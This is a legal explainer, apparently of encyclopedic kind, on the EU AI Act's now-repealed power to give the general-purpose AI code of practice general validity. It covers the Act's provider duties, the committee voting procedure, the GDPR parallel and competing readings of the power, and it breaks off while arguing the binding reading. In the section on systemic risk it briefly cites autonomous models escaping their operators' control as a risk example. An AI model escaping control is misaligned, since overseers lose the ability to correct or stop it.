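# The EU AI Act's power to give the general-purpose AI code of practice general validity

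## The law, the code and the power in brief

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. From 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force, Article 56(6) allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to approve a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models and to give that code "general validity" across the Union. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed this power on 27 July 2026. By then, many of the largest developers had signed a code and the Commission had found it adequate, but the Commission appears never to have approved it under Article 56(6).

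The evidence that the Commission never approved the code by implementing act is mostly the lack of any mention of an approval. *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, records that lawyers expected an approval act when the code came out. A month later, *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, still described approval as something the Commission may do. The Commission's main page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), reports the finding of adequacy but mentions no approval act. The Commission's question-and-answer page doesn't mention one either. It was last updated on 20 July 2026, a week before the power ended, though parts of it plainly date from the previous summer. Recital 41,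 an explanatory paragraph in the preamble to the amending regulation, is better evidence. It justifies the repeal partly on the ground that such codes do not strictly need approval by implementing act, and it would be odd to write that about a code the Commission had already approved.

The Act never defined "general validity", so it is harder to say what approval would have done. A code of practice normally commits only the companies that sign it. The phrase could suggest that approval would have extended the code to companies that had refused to sign it. Whether approval could have done so depends on what the law already required of every developer and what the code added.

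### General-purpose AI models and their providers

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. The legal definition depends on how general the model is, not on the technique used or how the model is released. As a rough guide in the Act's preamble, a model should normally qualify if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers dating from when the code was still in draft, states that a model that handles only images or only audio can also qualify if it is flexible enough.

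The Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, the company or other body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The duties apply whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever the provider is based, so a company in California or Hangzhou that supplies its model in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris. A business that modifies somebody else's model can itself become a provider, in which case its Article 53 duties should cover only the modification.

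Article 53 contains the duties of every provider. In the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, the European Commission's *Article 53*, they are these:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
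- Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on an official template.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters and architecture public are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model presents systemic risk.

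Systemic risk means the large-scale risk that the law attributes to the most capable models. The Commission's examples include models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and autonomous models that escape their operators' control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). In its early questions and answers, the Commission relied on an estimate from the research group Epoch AI to put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it on grounds such as the model's capabilities or number of users.

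Providers of these models have duties under Article 55 in addition to those under Article 53. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks it may pose, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

### The code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 leave many details open, such as which tests make a model evaluation good enough and how a web crawler should recognise that an author has reserved rights in a work. Article 56 therefore tasks the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice that supply the detail. The AI Board, in which each member state has one representative, advises the Commission on the Act and helped assess the resulting code.

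Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code. They began work in July 2024 and went through three rounds of consultation. More than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders' groups and member states took part, and the experts received over 1,600 written submissions. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the fourth and final version came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), published the same day, presented it as a voluntary tool.

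The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and any provider can use them. The Transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and matters to the few companies whose models present systemic risk. The chapters contain twelve commitments, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), and the drafters broke these down into 40 more concrete measures.

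Commitment to the code depends on the company's consent at every stage. A provider joins by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company. According to the European Commission's guidance on signing, there is no deadline, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. If the text of the code changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version. Providers may also opt out of chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code at all.

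In return, a signatory gets an easier way to prove that it obeys the law. Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance with their Article 53 duties until a harmonised standard is available, and Article 55(2) does the same for the duties that come with systemic risk. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body draws up at the Commission's request. It carries a stronger benefit, the presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that meets the standard is taken to meet the legal duties it covers unless the contrary is shown. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

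Providers of general-purpose AI models cannot yet rely on a standard to show that they comply with the law. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline of the law. In practice a provider either follows the code or makes its own case that it complies.

### Duties in the Act and measures in the code

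The Act's duties bind every provider within their scope, including those that have not signed the code. The code sets out particular measures for carrying out those duties, and only signatories undertake to follow them.

Copyright shows the difference. Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting any reservation by which rightsholders exclude their works from automated copying. It mentions "state-of-the-art technologies" but names none. The code is much more specific. One of its five copyright measures commits signatories to using web crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable signals. Marcelin and Apraxine note in their briefing that the choice of robots.txt was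 contentious. It was not designed for reserving copyright, and rightsholders complain that it gives them too few options, though they have not agreed on a replacement. A non-signatory must also respect the reservations, but it may find them by another method if it can show the Commission that the method works.

The gap between the Act's duty and the code's measure is wider still in the Safety and Security chapter. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risk but lets the provider decide how to organise the work. Measure 8.1 of the code covers the company's internal structure. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must define and allocate four kinds of responsibility: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must describe the arrangement in the safety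 framework that they write under another measure, and give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under the Act alone, a company could argue that it manages its risks competently with a different division of labour.

The Commission says the code "does not impose obligations" and only guides providers in meeting those they already have. When the final text appeared, some representatives of technology companies objected that certain measures went beyond the scope of the Act. This disagreement has limited consequences while the code is voluntary, since a company that thinks a measure excessive can stay out or leave. It would matter far more if a public authority could make the measures binding on everyone. That would create new duties if the industry's objection is correct, and even if the Commission is right, it would take away providers' choice of how to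 meet their existing ones.

### The operative sentence of the old Article 56(6)

The old paragraph set up two steps. First, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their finding. This adequacy assessment still exists in amended form. Second, the Commission could choose to "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the ...", in the old wording preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, part of the nonprofit's online edition of the Act. It had to do this through an implementing act, which is a binding Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for carrying out an EU law without changing that law. The Commission would have had to adopt it under a procedure that involves a committee of member-state representatives.

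People understandably asked about non-signatories, because approval takes the form of a binding act. The only limit on "general" validity is the territory of the Union, and nothing confines the effect to companies that signed. The adequacy assessment had also already covered whether the code was good enough, so readers naturally look for something more that approval would have added.

Other parts of the Act suggest that general validity would not make the code compulsory. Article 56(7) lets the AI Office "invite" providers to adhere to a code, which suggests that adherence is voluntary. Article 56(9) contains a separate power to adopt binding common rules on how to carry out Articles 53 and 55, but only if no code can be finalised in time or the code proves inadequate. The Commission also took the narrower view in its questions and answers from the drafting period. It wrote that approval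 would make adherence to the code a means of demonstrating compliance, without a presumption of conformity, and that providers could still demonstrate compliance in other ways.

On that reading, it is not obvious what approval would add if the Commission's guidance on signing is right. By the summer of 2025, that guidance attached the same benefit to the adequacy assessment alone, so providers could rely on the code once the AI Office and the Board had found it adequate.

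### Timeline

The Commission could use the power for only part of the two years, because no finished code existed until July 2025 and Chapter V of the Act, which contains Article 56, began to apply only on 2 August 2025. The repeal came six days before the Commission could first fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model.

- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, with the approval power in Article 56(6).
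- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the code.
- **1 August 2025:** The Commission publishes its assessment that the code is adequate. The AI Board assesses it separately and reaches the same conclusion.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into line.
- **24 July 2026:** The amending regulation, dated 8 July, appears in the Official Journal.
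- **27 July 2026:** The amendment enters into force and the approval power ends.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over providers begin, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as reported by Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
- **24 August 2026:** The AI Office sends providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

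## How the Commission could approve a code

The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate in August 2025, but this was not approval under Article 56(6), which required an implementing act. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, a blog post by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that had commented on the drafts, however, reported that the Board and the Commission had approved the code. The Commission's own page on the code calls the finding an "endorsement".

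Lawyers also disagreed about the legal effect of approving and signing the code. While the code was still in draft, Martin Ebers argued in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that it would take effect only if the Commission approved it by implementing act, and that following it would then create a presumption of conformity. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* attached a similar presumption to signing the code. The Commission instead reserved the presumption for harmonised standards and let providers rely on the code without an approval act.

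| | Signature | Adequacy assessment (until July 2026) | Approval (until July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The provider | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states |
| Test | None, except that the person signing can bind the company | Whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 | None in the article |
| Form | A signed form sent to the AI Office | A published assessment | An implementing act |
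| Stated effect | The provider commits to the code's measures | Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, according to Commission guidance | "General validity within the Union", which the Act did not define |

### Signature

A provider does not need to have every measure in place when it signs. The European Commission says in its guidance on signing that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time, and that the AI Office will not necessarily treat a late start as a broken commitment. Once a provider has signed, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the provider keeps to the code. A company whose models pose no systemic risk may still sign the Safety and Security chapter, but it should specify which models the chapter will cover.

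The Commission's list of signatories contains 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

### The adequacy assessment of August 2025

The Act's definitions treat every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore issued the AI Office's part of the assessment, as a formal opinion dated 1 August 2025, and the Board published its own document. The Commission would also have decided whether to approve the code, but approval, unlike the assessment, required a binding vote by the member states.

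MediaLaws gives the fullest account of what the opinion examined. The Commission went through the code chapter by chapter and compared it with the Act:

- **Transparency.** The Commission found that the chapter's documentation form lets providers record information about their models consistently and keep it up to date, as the two documentation duties in Article 53 require.
- **Copyright.** It found that the chapter supports the duty to have a copyright policy, for example by excluding known piracy websites from data collection. Following the chapter does not amount to complying with copyright law itself, which rests on national rules implementing EU directives.
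- **Safety and Security.** It found the guidance on assessing and mitigating systemic risk adequate, including the appendices on how to evaluate models. According to Digital Policy Alert, the opinion also dealt with the reporting of serious incidents and with cybersecurity.

MediaLaws does not match any chapter to the remaining Article 53 duty, the summary of training content, although codes were expected under Article 56(2) to address how detailed the summary should be. The Commission had published a separate template for the summary a week earlier.

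The opinion also considered whether the code met the drafting standards in Article 56. These include clear objectives, attention to the needs of everyone affected and, "as appropriate", key performance indicators (measurable targets for judging progress). The code has no such indicators. The Commission accepted this because the rules were new and the participants differed widely in capacity, but it encouraged them to develop some later. MediaLaws criticises the opinion for mostly ignoring how the experts had written the code. It objects that the four working groups, with about 300 members each, could comment but took no part in the writing, while providers had separate workshops with the drafters.

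None of the published summaries of the opinion mentions approval by implementing act. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* says that the code is voluntary, that adherence may be evidence of compliance, and that the Commission may reassess the code's adequacy later. The European Commission's page on the AI Board similarly describes the joint result as confirmation of "an adequate voluntary tool". Summaries leave things out, but an act giving the code a new legal status across the Union would have been the main news.

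The finding's one consequence under the Act itself was that the Commission could not impose common rules under Article 56(9). The code was finished and had a favourable opinion one day before the deadline of 2 August 2025, so neither condition for imposing them was met.

The Commission followed the same route a year later for a different code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. According to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission issued an opinion on 8 July 2026 finding that code adequate, and the AI Board endorsed the finding the next day. The firm described the result as a voluntary instrument "recognised throughout the Union". If an opinion is enough for such recognition, a provider that wanted only a reliable way to prove compliance had little reason to press for an implementing act.

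### From draft to adoption

The Commission could choose whether to approve a code. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists six subjects on which the AI Act obliges the Commission to adopt implementing acts, such as the procedure for fining providers of general-purpose AI models. It lists the approval of a code separately, among the acts the Commission may adopt if it sees a need.

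If the Commission had decided to approve the code, Article 56(6) of the AI Act would have required it to use the examination procedure referred to in Article 98(2). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out the rules for this procedure, through which member states control how the Commission uses its implementing powers. Member states can block the Commission under the examination procedure, whereas under the lighter advisory procedure the Commission must take the opinion of the member states' committee into account but can depart from it.

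1. **Draft.** The Commission would have sent a draft approval act to a committee of member-state representatives, normally at least 14 days before the meeting. A Commission official chairs the committee but has no vote.
2. **Discussion.** Members may suggest amendments, and the chair must look for the solution with the widest support. In justified cases the chair can replace the meeting with a written procedure, in which a state that neither objects nor abstains by the deadline counts as agreeing. Any one state can normally end the written procedure and force a meeting.
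3. **Vote.** After a positive opinion the Commission must adopt the act, and after a negative one it must not. If there is no majority either way, the committee has delivered no opinion, and the Commission may adopt the act unless one of three exceptions applies.
4. **Revision or appeal.** Where the vote blocks adoption, the chair can bring an amended draft back to the committee within two months or refer the draft to an appeal committee within one month. The appeal committee also consists of member-state representatives and votes by the same majority. It must give its opinion within two months of the referral.
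5. **Result of the appeal.** A positive opinion obliges the Commission to adopt the act and a negative opinion forbids it. If the appeal committee delivers no opinion, the Commission may adopt.

The discussion would have concerned the act approving the code, and probably not the code's wording. Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code that others had written, but did not mention rewriting it. A government that disliked one of the 40 measures would have had to oppose approval or hope for a revised code.

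This committee was separate from the AI Board, although the member states are represented in both. The Board has only an advisory role on draft implementing acts, and a member state chairs it. Its favourable assessment in August 2025 did not commit any government to vote for approval.

The European Parliament had no vote. Either the Parliament or the Council could have told the Commission that the draft implementing act went beyond the powers in the AI Act. The Commission would then have had to review the draft and say whether it would keep, amend or withdraw it. Such an objection was quite likely. Ebers had pointed out on Verfassungsblog that an implementing act may neither amend nor supplement the law it implements, and had argued that several measures in the third draft of the code did so, including a duty to commission outside assessments of systemic risk before releasing a model.

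The Commission never approved the code, although it had enough time to do so. Nearly a year passed between the adequacy assessment and the repeal, and even a vote that went to the appeal committee could have finished in about four months.

### A worked vote

A positive opinion needs a qualified majority, which the Council also uses for most EU laws. At least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. A negative opinion needs the same majority against the draft.

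Suppose that 17 states with 63% of the EU's population voted to approve the code, and the other ten, with 37%, voted against. The supporters have two more states than they need, but too little of the population for a positive opinion. The opponents are far short of the qualified majority needed for a negative one. The committee has therefore delivered no opinion, and the decision goes back to the Commission. If Sweden, which has a little over 2% of the population, had switched from opposing the code to supporting it, the Commission would have been obliged to adopt the act.

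The table adds three other votes for comparison.

| In favour | Against | Committee's opinion | What the Commission could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 states, 63% | 10 states, 37% | None | Adopt or not, as it chose, unless an exception applied |
| 18 states, 66% | 9 states, 34% | Positive | It had to adopt |
| 12 states, 45% | 15 states, 55% | None, but most states opposed | Not adopt; revise the draft or appeal |
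| 9 states, 30% | 18 states, 70% | Negative | Not adopt; revise the draft or appeal |

The third vote falls under one of the exceptions. The Commission cannot adopt a draft without an opinion if a simple majority of the states (at least 14) opposes it, however small those states are. An abstention makes a positive opinion harder to reach but does not count as opposition under this rule.

### Human health and safety

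The European Parliament and Council also barred the Commission from adopting a draft without an opinion if the AI Act prohibited it, which Article 56(6) did not, or if the draft concerned certain sensitive subjects, including "the protection of the health or safety of humans". If that exception covered the code, the 17 states in the example would not have been enough for the Commission to go ahead after the first vote.

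The Safety and Security chapter closely concerns human health and safety, since the systemic risks it addresses include help with making chemical or biological weapons, while the Transparency and Copyright chapters have little to do with either. One could argue that the Safety and Security chapter regulates how companies manage risk and protects people only indirectly. The regulation gives this argument some support, because its list of subjects suited to the examination procedure includes both "security and safety" and the protection of human health or safety, while its list of subjects that block adoption includes only the second. General security measures may therefore fall outside the blocking list.

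Even so, the exception would probably have applied to an act approving the whole code, because it covers any act that "concerns" human health or safety, even if that is not the act's main purpose. The Commission never tested this. An act approving only the first two chapters, if Article 56(6) allowed one, would have avoided the question.

The exception would have been more likely to delay approval than to prevent it. The Commission could have referred the draft to the appeal committee, and if the same 17 states had voted the same way there, the result would again have been no opinion. The health and safety exception does not apply at that stage, so the Commission may adopt the draft. Votes on genetically modified food have often produced no majority in either committee, leaving the decision to the Commission. However, the Commission has committed to avoid, as far as possible, going against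 a predominant position in the appeal committee on sensitive subjects such as consumer health.

### What Article 56(6) did not require

Nearly all the conditions on approval were procedural. The article did not explicitly require the code to pass the adequacy assessment first, though the order of the text suggests it. Approving a code that the Commission had found inadequate would also have been hard to defend.

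The Commission could have approved the code without a request from the signatories, even against the wishes of companies that had signed because the code was voluntary.

The Act also set no minimum number of signatories or minimum market share for approving a code, whereas many countries set such thresholds before they extend a collective labour agreement. The Commission could legally have approved a code with three signatories, just as it could one with 21, and Meta's refusal to sign was not a legal obstacle.

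Companies that had not signed a code had no right to a hearing on its approval. Article 56(3) allowed the AI Office to invite all providers to help draw up a code, but at the drafting stage a provider could comment in the belief that it would remain free to decline the final version. The Act left open whether approval could affect non-signatories. If it could, they would have needed a chance to respond to that prospect in particular. Under the committee procedure, they would have had to rely on a sympathetic government to raise their concerns.

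Article 56(6) set no expiry date for an approval. The AI Office intends to review the code at least every two years, but the article did not specify whether an approval would carry over to a revised text, lapse, or continue to apply to the old one. The safest course would have been to write an end date into the approval act or to submit each new version to the committee again.

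## The same phrase in data protection law

The AI Act does not define "general validity", but the phrase was already in EU law. It appears in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which dates from 2016. Article 40 of the GDPR covers codes of conduct, in which an industry sets out how its members should apply data protection law. Under Article 40(9), the Commission may decide that such a code has "general validity within the Union".

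Under the GDPR, general validity lets companies outside the law's reach join a code and receive personal data from Europe on that basis. It does not appear to bind companies that have not joined. The Commission seems never to have granted it, so the evidence for its effect comes only from the text of the law and regulators' guidance.

### The two provisions side by side

The GDPR and the old Article 56(6) of the AI Act both let the Commission adopt an implementing act, and both require it to use the examination procedure. The wording is so close that the AI Act's legislators probably borrowed it from the GDPR.

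The Commission's task differs between the two laws, though. Under *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*, which contains Article 40 of the GDPR, the Commission decides on an "approved code of conduct", one that a national data protection authority has already approved after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities sit together. Under the AI Act, the Commission would have approved the code and given it general validity in a single act.

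| | GDPR, Article 40 | AI Act, Article 56 (until July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the code | An association or other body that represents the companies concerned | For the 2025 code, independent experts whom the AI Office appointed |
| Who approves it | A national data protection authority | The Commission |
| Condition for general validity | Approval, and an EDPB opinion that the code complies with the GDPR | None in express terms |
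| Who gives general validity | The Commission, by implementing act | The Commission, in the act of approval |
| Stated consequences | Companies outside the GDPR's reach may join the code as a basis for data transfers, and the Commission must publicise the code | None |

### From an association's draft to the Commission

A trade association or similar body drafts a GDPR code. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019) require the association to show that it represents its sector, for example by the number or percentage of companies that might join. The draft must do more than repeat the GDPR. If it covers private companies, it must also name a monitoring body, which checks that members follow the code and acts against those that do not, up to excluding them.

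The association submits the draft to a national authority. If the code covers data processing in only one member state, that authority decides alone and the procedure ends there.

A code that covers several states takes longer to approve. The authority notifies its counterparts, asks up to two of them to help with the review, and sends its draft approval to all the authorities concerned, which have 30 days to respond. It must then obtain the EDPB's opinion before it approves the code. If the opinion is favourable, the EDPB submits the opinion to the Commission, which may choose to grant the code general validity.

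The EU Cloud Code of Conduct has been through every stage except the last. It covers cloud companies that process data for business customers. SCOPE Europe, which monitors the code, submitted it to the Belgian data protection authority (DPA). According to Lexgo's *The Belgian DPA approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct* (2021), the EDPB gave a favourable opinion on 19 May 2021. The Belgian DPA approved the code a day later in its *Approval decision of the EU Data Protection Code of Conduct* (2021).

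Cloud companies could then use the code without any act by the Commission. By the end of 2025, they had declared that more than 1,750 services adhered to it, according to SCOPE Europe's *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025* (2025).

The ordinary legal benefits of a GDPR code also depend on approval by the authority, not on general validity. A company can use its adherence to help show that it complies with the GDPR, and authorities take adherence into account when they set fines. Adherence does not guarantee compliance or make a company immune from penalties. A company already subject to the GDPR therefore has little to gain from general validity.

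### What general validity allows

General validity matters when personal data leaves the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Unless the Commission has recognised the destination country's data protection as sufficient, a company that sends data there normally needs "appropriate safeguards" under Article 46 of the GDPR. Standard contractual clauses are one option. Codes of conduct are another under Article 46(2)(e), provided that the recipient also makes binding and enforceable commitments to apply the code's safeguards.

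Article 40(3) of the GDPR lets recipients that are not themselves subject to the regulation adhere to codes. The Bavarian data protection authority (BayLDA) wrote in *EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DS-GVO)* (2017) that probably only codes with general validity could be used this way. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2021 on Codes of Conduct as tools for transfers* (2022) state without qualification that a code needs general validity to be the basis for a transfer.

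The EDPB gives the example of an Italian company with affiliates in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Belgium. The group stores data with a cloud provider that has no presence in the EU. If the provider has joined a suitable code for cloud services, all five companies can send it data on that basis without joining the code themselves. Binding corporate rules, another Article 46 safeguard, would suit this case less well, because they cover transfers within a group of companies and require the group to have a presence in the EEA.

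Joining the code is not enough for the cloud provider. It must also bind itself legally, most simply in its contract with the company that sends the data. Among other things, the contract has to do the following:

- Give the people whose data the provider receives a right to enforce the code against it, and to claim compensation in a court where they live.
- Give the company that sends the data a right to enforce the code too.
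- Oblige the provider to report any breach of the code that comes to light, both to that company and to the company's data protection authority.

When it joins, the provider must also declare that it has no reason to believe its country's laws will prevent it from following the code. The EDPB drew up its requirements with the *Schrems II* judgment of 2020 in mind. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States, because of American authorities' access to the data.

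### Companies still have to join

According to the EDPB, the national authority first approves the code and the Commission then grants it general validity. Companies outside the EEA may adhere to it only after both steps. General validity therefore lets these companies adhere to the code, but a company that does not adhere has no duties under it.

This evidence concerns foreign companies, which the EU could not easily bind in any case. But the EDPB's guidelines also count against the view that general validity binds every company in the sector within the EU and merely opens the code to those outside. They state that companies sending data from the EU "do not necessarily have to adhere" to a transfer code, although such a code must have general validity before anyone can use it. In a second example, about health research, organisations in the EEA adhere to the code alongside the foreign organisations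 that receive their data. The EEA organisations would not need to adhere if general validity already bound them.

The cloud example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies sending the data are customers, and one would not expect a code for cloud providers to bind their customers. In the health research example, both sides belong to the sector that the code covers, so this problem does not arise.

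The EDPB was explaining how to use codes for transfers, and did not directly discuss whether general validity could bind companies that don't join a code. In 2017, BayLDA expected further discussion of the exact binding effect of a declaration of general validity. But binding a whole sector would be a much bigger consequence than creating a new basis for data transfers, so the EDPB would have had good reason to mention it. Its 2019 guidelines describe codes as voluntary, and their section on the Commission's role mentions only publicity and transfers as consequences of general validity.

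### The record up to late 2026

The Commission appears never to have granted general validity to a GDPR code. As with the AI code, the evidence is mainly the lack of any record of such an act. That lack is stronger evidence here than for the AI code, because Article 40(10) of the GDPR requires the Commission to publicise any code that receives general validity.

There have been few candidates. In a 2024 report, the Commission counted only two transnational and six national codes, according to SCOPE Europe's *Echoes of Synergy*. By January 2026 there were three codes with European reach on the French data protection authority's map, CNIL's *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026):

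- **EU Cloud Code of Conduct.** The approved code covers Article 28 of the GDPR, on companies that process data for others, and related articles. It is not a basis for transfers. The organisation behind it is drafting a separate module for that purpose, which will take effect only after an EDPB opinion, approval by the lead authority and a grant of general validity, as explained in EU Cloud CoC's *Providing a robust cloud-specific solution for international data transfers*. At the end of 2025 SCOPE Europe was still preparing to submit the module to the authorities, and in October 2026 the code's website still described it as a draft.
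- **CISPE.** This code comes from an association of European cloud infrastructure companies. The EDPB's public register, EDPB's *Codes of conduct*, lists it as a code for companies subject to the GDPR, like the EU Cloud Code, and mentions no grant of general validity for either.
- **EUCROF.** This code covers companies that carry out clinical research for others. There is no sign that the Commission has granted it general validity.

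Regulators and industry want codes to be used more for transfers. Speakers at a 2026 panel that included the EDPB's chair described codes of conduct as an underused tool, according to SCOPE Europe's *CPDP 2026 and 5 Years of the EU Cloud CoC* (2026). In May 2026 an official at Norway's data protection authority called for more work on a centralised approach to codes, according to Newman's *EU GDPR codes of conduct better option for global data transfers* (2026).

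The procedure may be part of the problem. In their *Joint Comments*, SRIW and SCOPE Europe, two organisations that work on industry codes, pointed to the implementing act as an additional requirement for transfer codes and asked for a more efficient process. An association that wants its code to cover transfers must satisfy a national authority and the EDPB, then wait for the Commission and a vote by the member states. An association that only wants a code for companies already subject to the GDPR can stop at the authority's approval.

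### National codes and Union-level codes

The GDPR is an imperfect guide to the AI Act because a GDPR code can start in a single country. The EDPB's register includes a code for Austrian insurance brokers and another for Danish parish councils. "General validity within the Union" could therefore be geographical in the GDPR, meaning that the Commission extends a code from some member states to all of them.

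The EDPB describes general validity as something the Commission may grant to an approved transnational code, so the Commission cannot grant it to a purely national one. The Danish parish councils' code would first have to cover processing in at least one other state and go through the EDPB. A transnational code need not cover the whole Union. Its drafters must list the countries where they intend it to apply, and two are enough. A grant could therefore greatly extend the territory of a code written for Belgium and the Netherlands.

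General validity would not extend an AI Act code to more member states. Article 56(1), in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, provides for codes drawn up "at Union level". No national authority has to approve them first, and providers could already use the 2025 code in every member state.

The GDPR's use of general validity for data transfers has no equivalent in the AI Act either. A cloud company in India may fall outside the GDPR and need a special way to join a code. A provider in India that places a model on the EU market doesn't need one, because the AI Act already applies to it. In the AI Act, general validity therefore either added little or meant something different from what it means in the GDPR.

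## Would general validity have bound providers that did not sign?

General validity would probably not have bound providers that did not sign the code. The AI Act let them prove compliance in their own way, and an implementing act could not have taken that freedom away. But no court ever ruled on what "general validity" meant, and lawyers who considered it disagreed.

Take a company that has trained a model with systemic risk and has not signed the code. Its own staff test the model for dangerous capabilities. The Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to using independent external evaluators as well. If the Commission had approved the code, the company's position would have depended on which of three readings was right:

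- **The reliance reading.** Any provider anywhere in the Union could have relied on the code to demonstrate compliance, and non-signatories would have owed nothing new. The company could have kept its testing in-house if it could show that the testing satisfied Article 55.
- **The yardstick reading.** The code would have stayed optional, but the Commission would have judged other means of compliance against it. The company would have had to show that its own testing was about as good as testing by outsiders.
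- **The binding reading.** The code's measures would have become rules for every provider. The company would have had to bring in external evaluators.

### Who supports which reading

The reliance reading has the most support, including the European Commission's. In its questions and answers from the drafting period, the Commission treated an approved code as one way among others to prove compliance. A provider that chose another way would have to take "adequate, effective, and proportionate" measures, which might include reporting to the AI Office. The Act already required something close to this of such a provider. The Portuguese government's list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, also describes general validity as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

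The legal scholar Gustavo Gil Gasiola took the same view in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), writing that providers could voluntarily adhere to the code once the Commission had approved it. He said this in passing and did not analyse the words "general validity". *EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the code as generally valid, not legally binding, and one option for demonstrating compliance. But it attributes the general validity to the August 2025 endorsement, which was only the adequacy assessment. The note is therefore better evidence of how practitioners understood the phrase than of what an approval act would have done.

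No published author appears to defend the yardstick reading as the meaning of "general validity", but several describe the code as a yardstick whether or not it is approved. Gasiola thought it could serve as a regulatory benchmark even if some providers did not join. A policy brief from interface, a think tank, calls the code technically voluntary but predicts that it will show how the Commission will interpret the Act. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a commentary on the first draft, described the system as "comply or explain".

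The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* similarly says that companies that don't sign that separate code, which covers marking and labelling, may have to carry out a gap analysis comparing their own measures with the code's. The Commission gave this advice without an approval act. A detailed code becomes a benchmark because it is the best available guide to what the regulator expects. Approval would have given the benchmark more authority, but a provider could still have argued that a different method worked.

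Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, argue for the binding reading. They compare general validity with German labour law, under which the state can make a collective agreement binding on a whole sector. An approval act could likewise have turned the code into enforceable standards for every provider, including those that took no part in drafting it. They also consider a narrower reading, modelled on the GDPR, defensible, although they find it hard to reconcile with the rest of Article 56. When they wrote, in March 2025, the Commission had told them that it would provide guidance on the phrase but had not yet done so.

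Under a variant of the binding reading, the code would have remained a means of proving compliance but become the only one, even for providers that chose not to sign. The argument is that the Act gave a generally valid code no new legal quality, so the code could only have become more general by excluding other means of proof. The company in the example would have needed external evaluators under this variant too. Given these consequences, the Commission would have had good reason to wait until the code had proved itself and no adequate alternative had emerged.

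### The case for the binding reading

The ordinary meaning of "general" suggests that approval would also have affected providers that did not sign. A general rule applies to a whole class, and the class here would be providers of general-purpose AI models in the Union.

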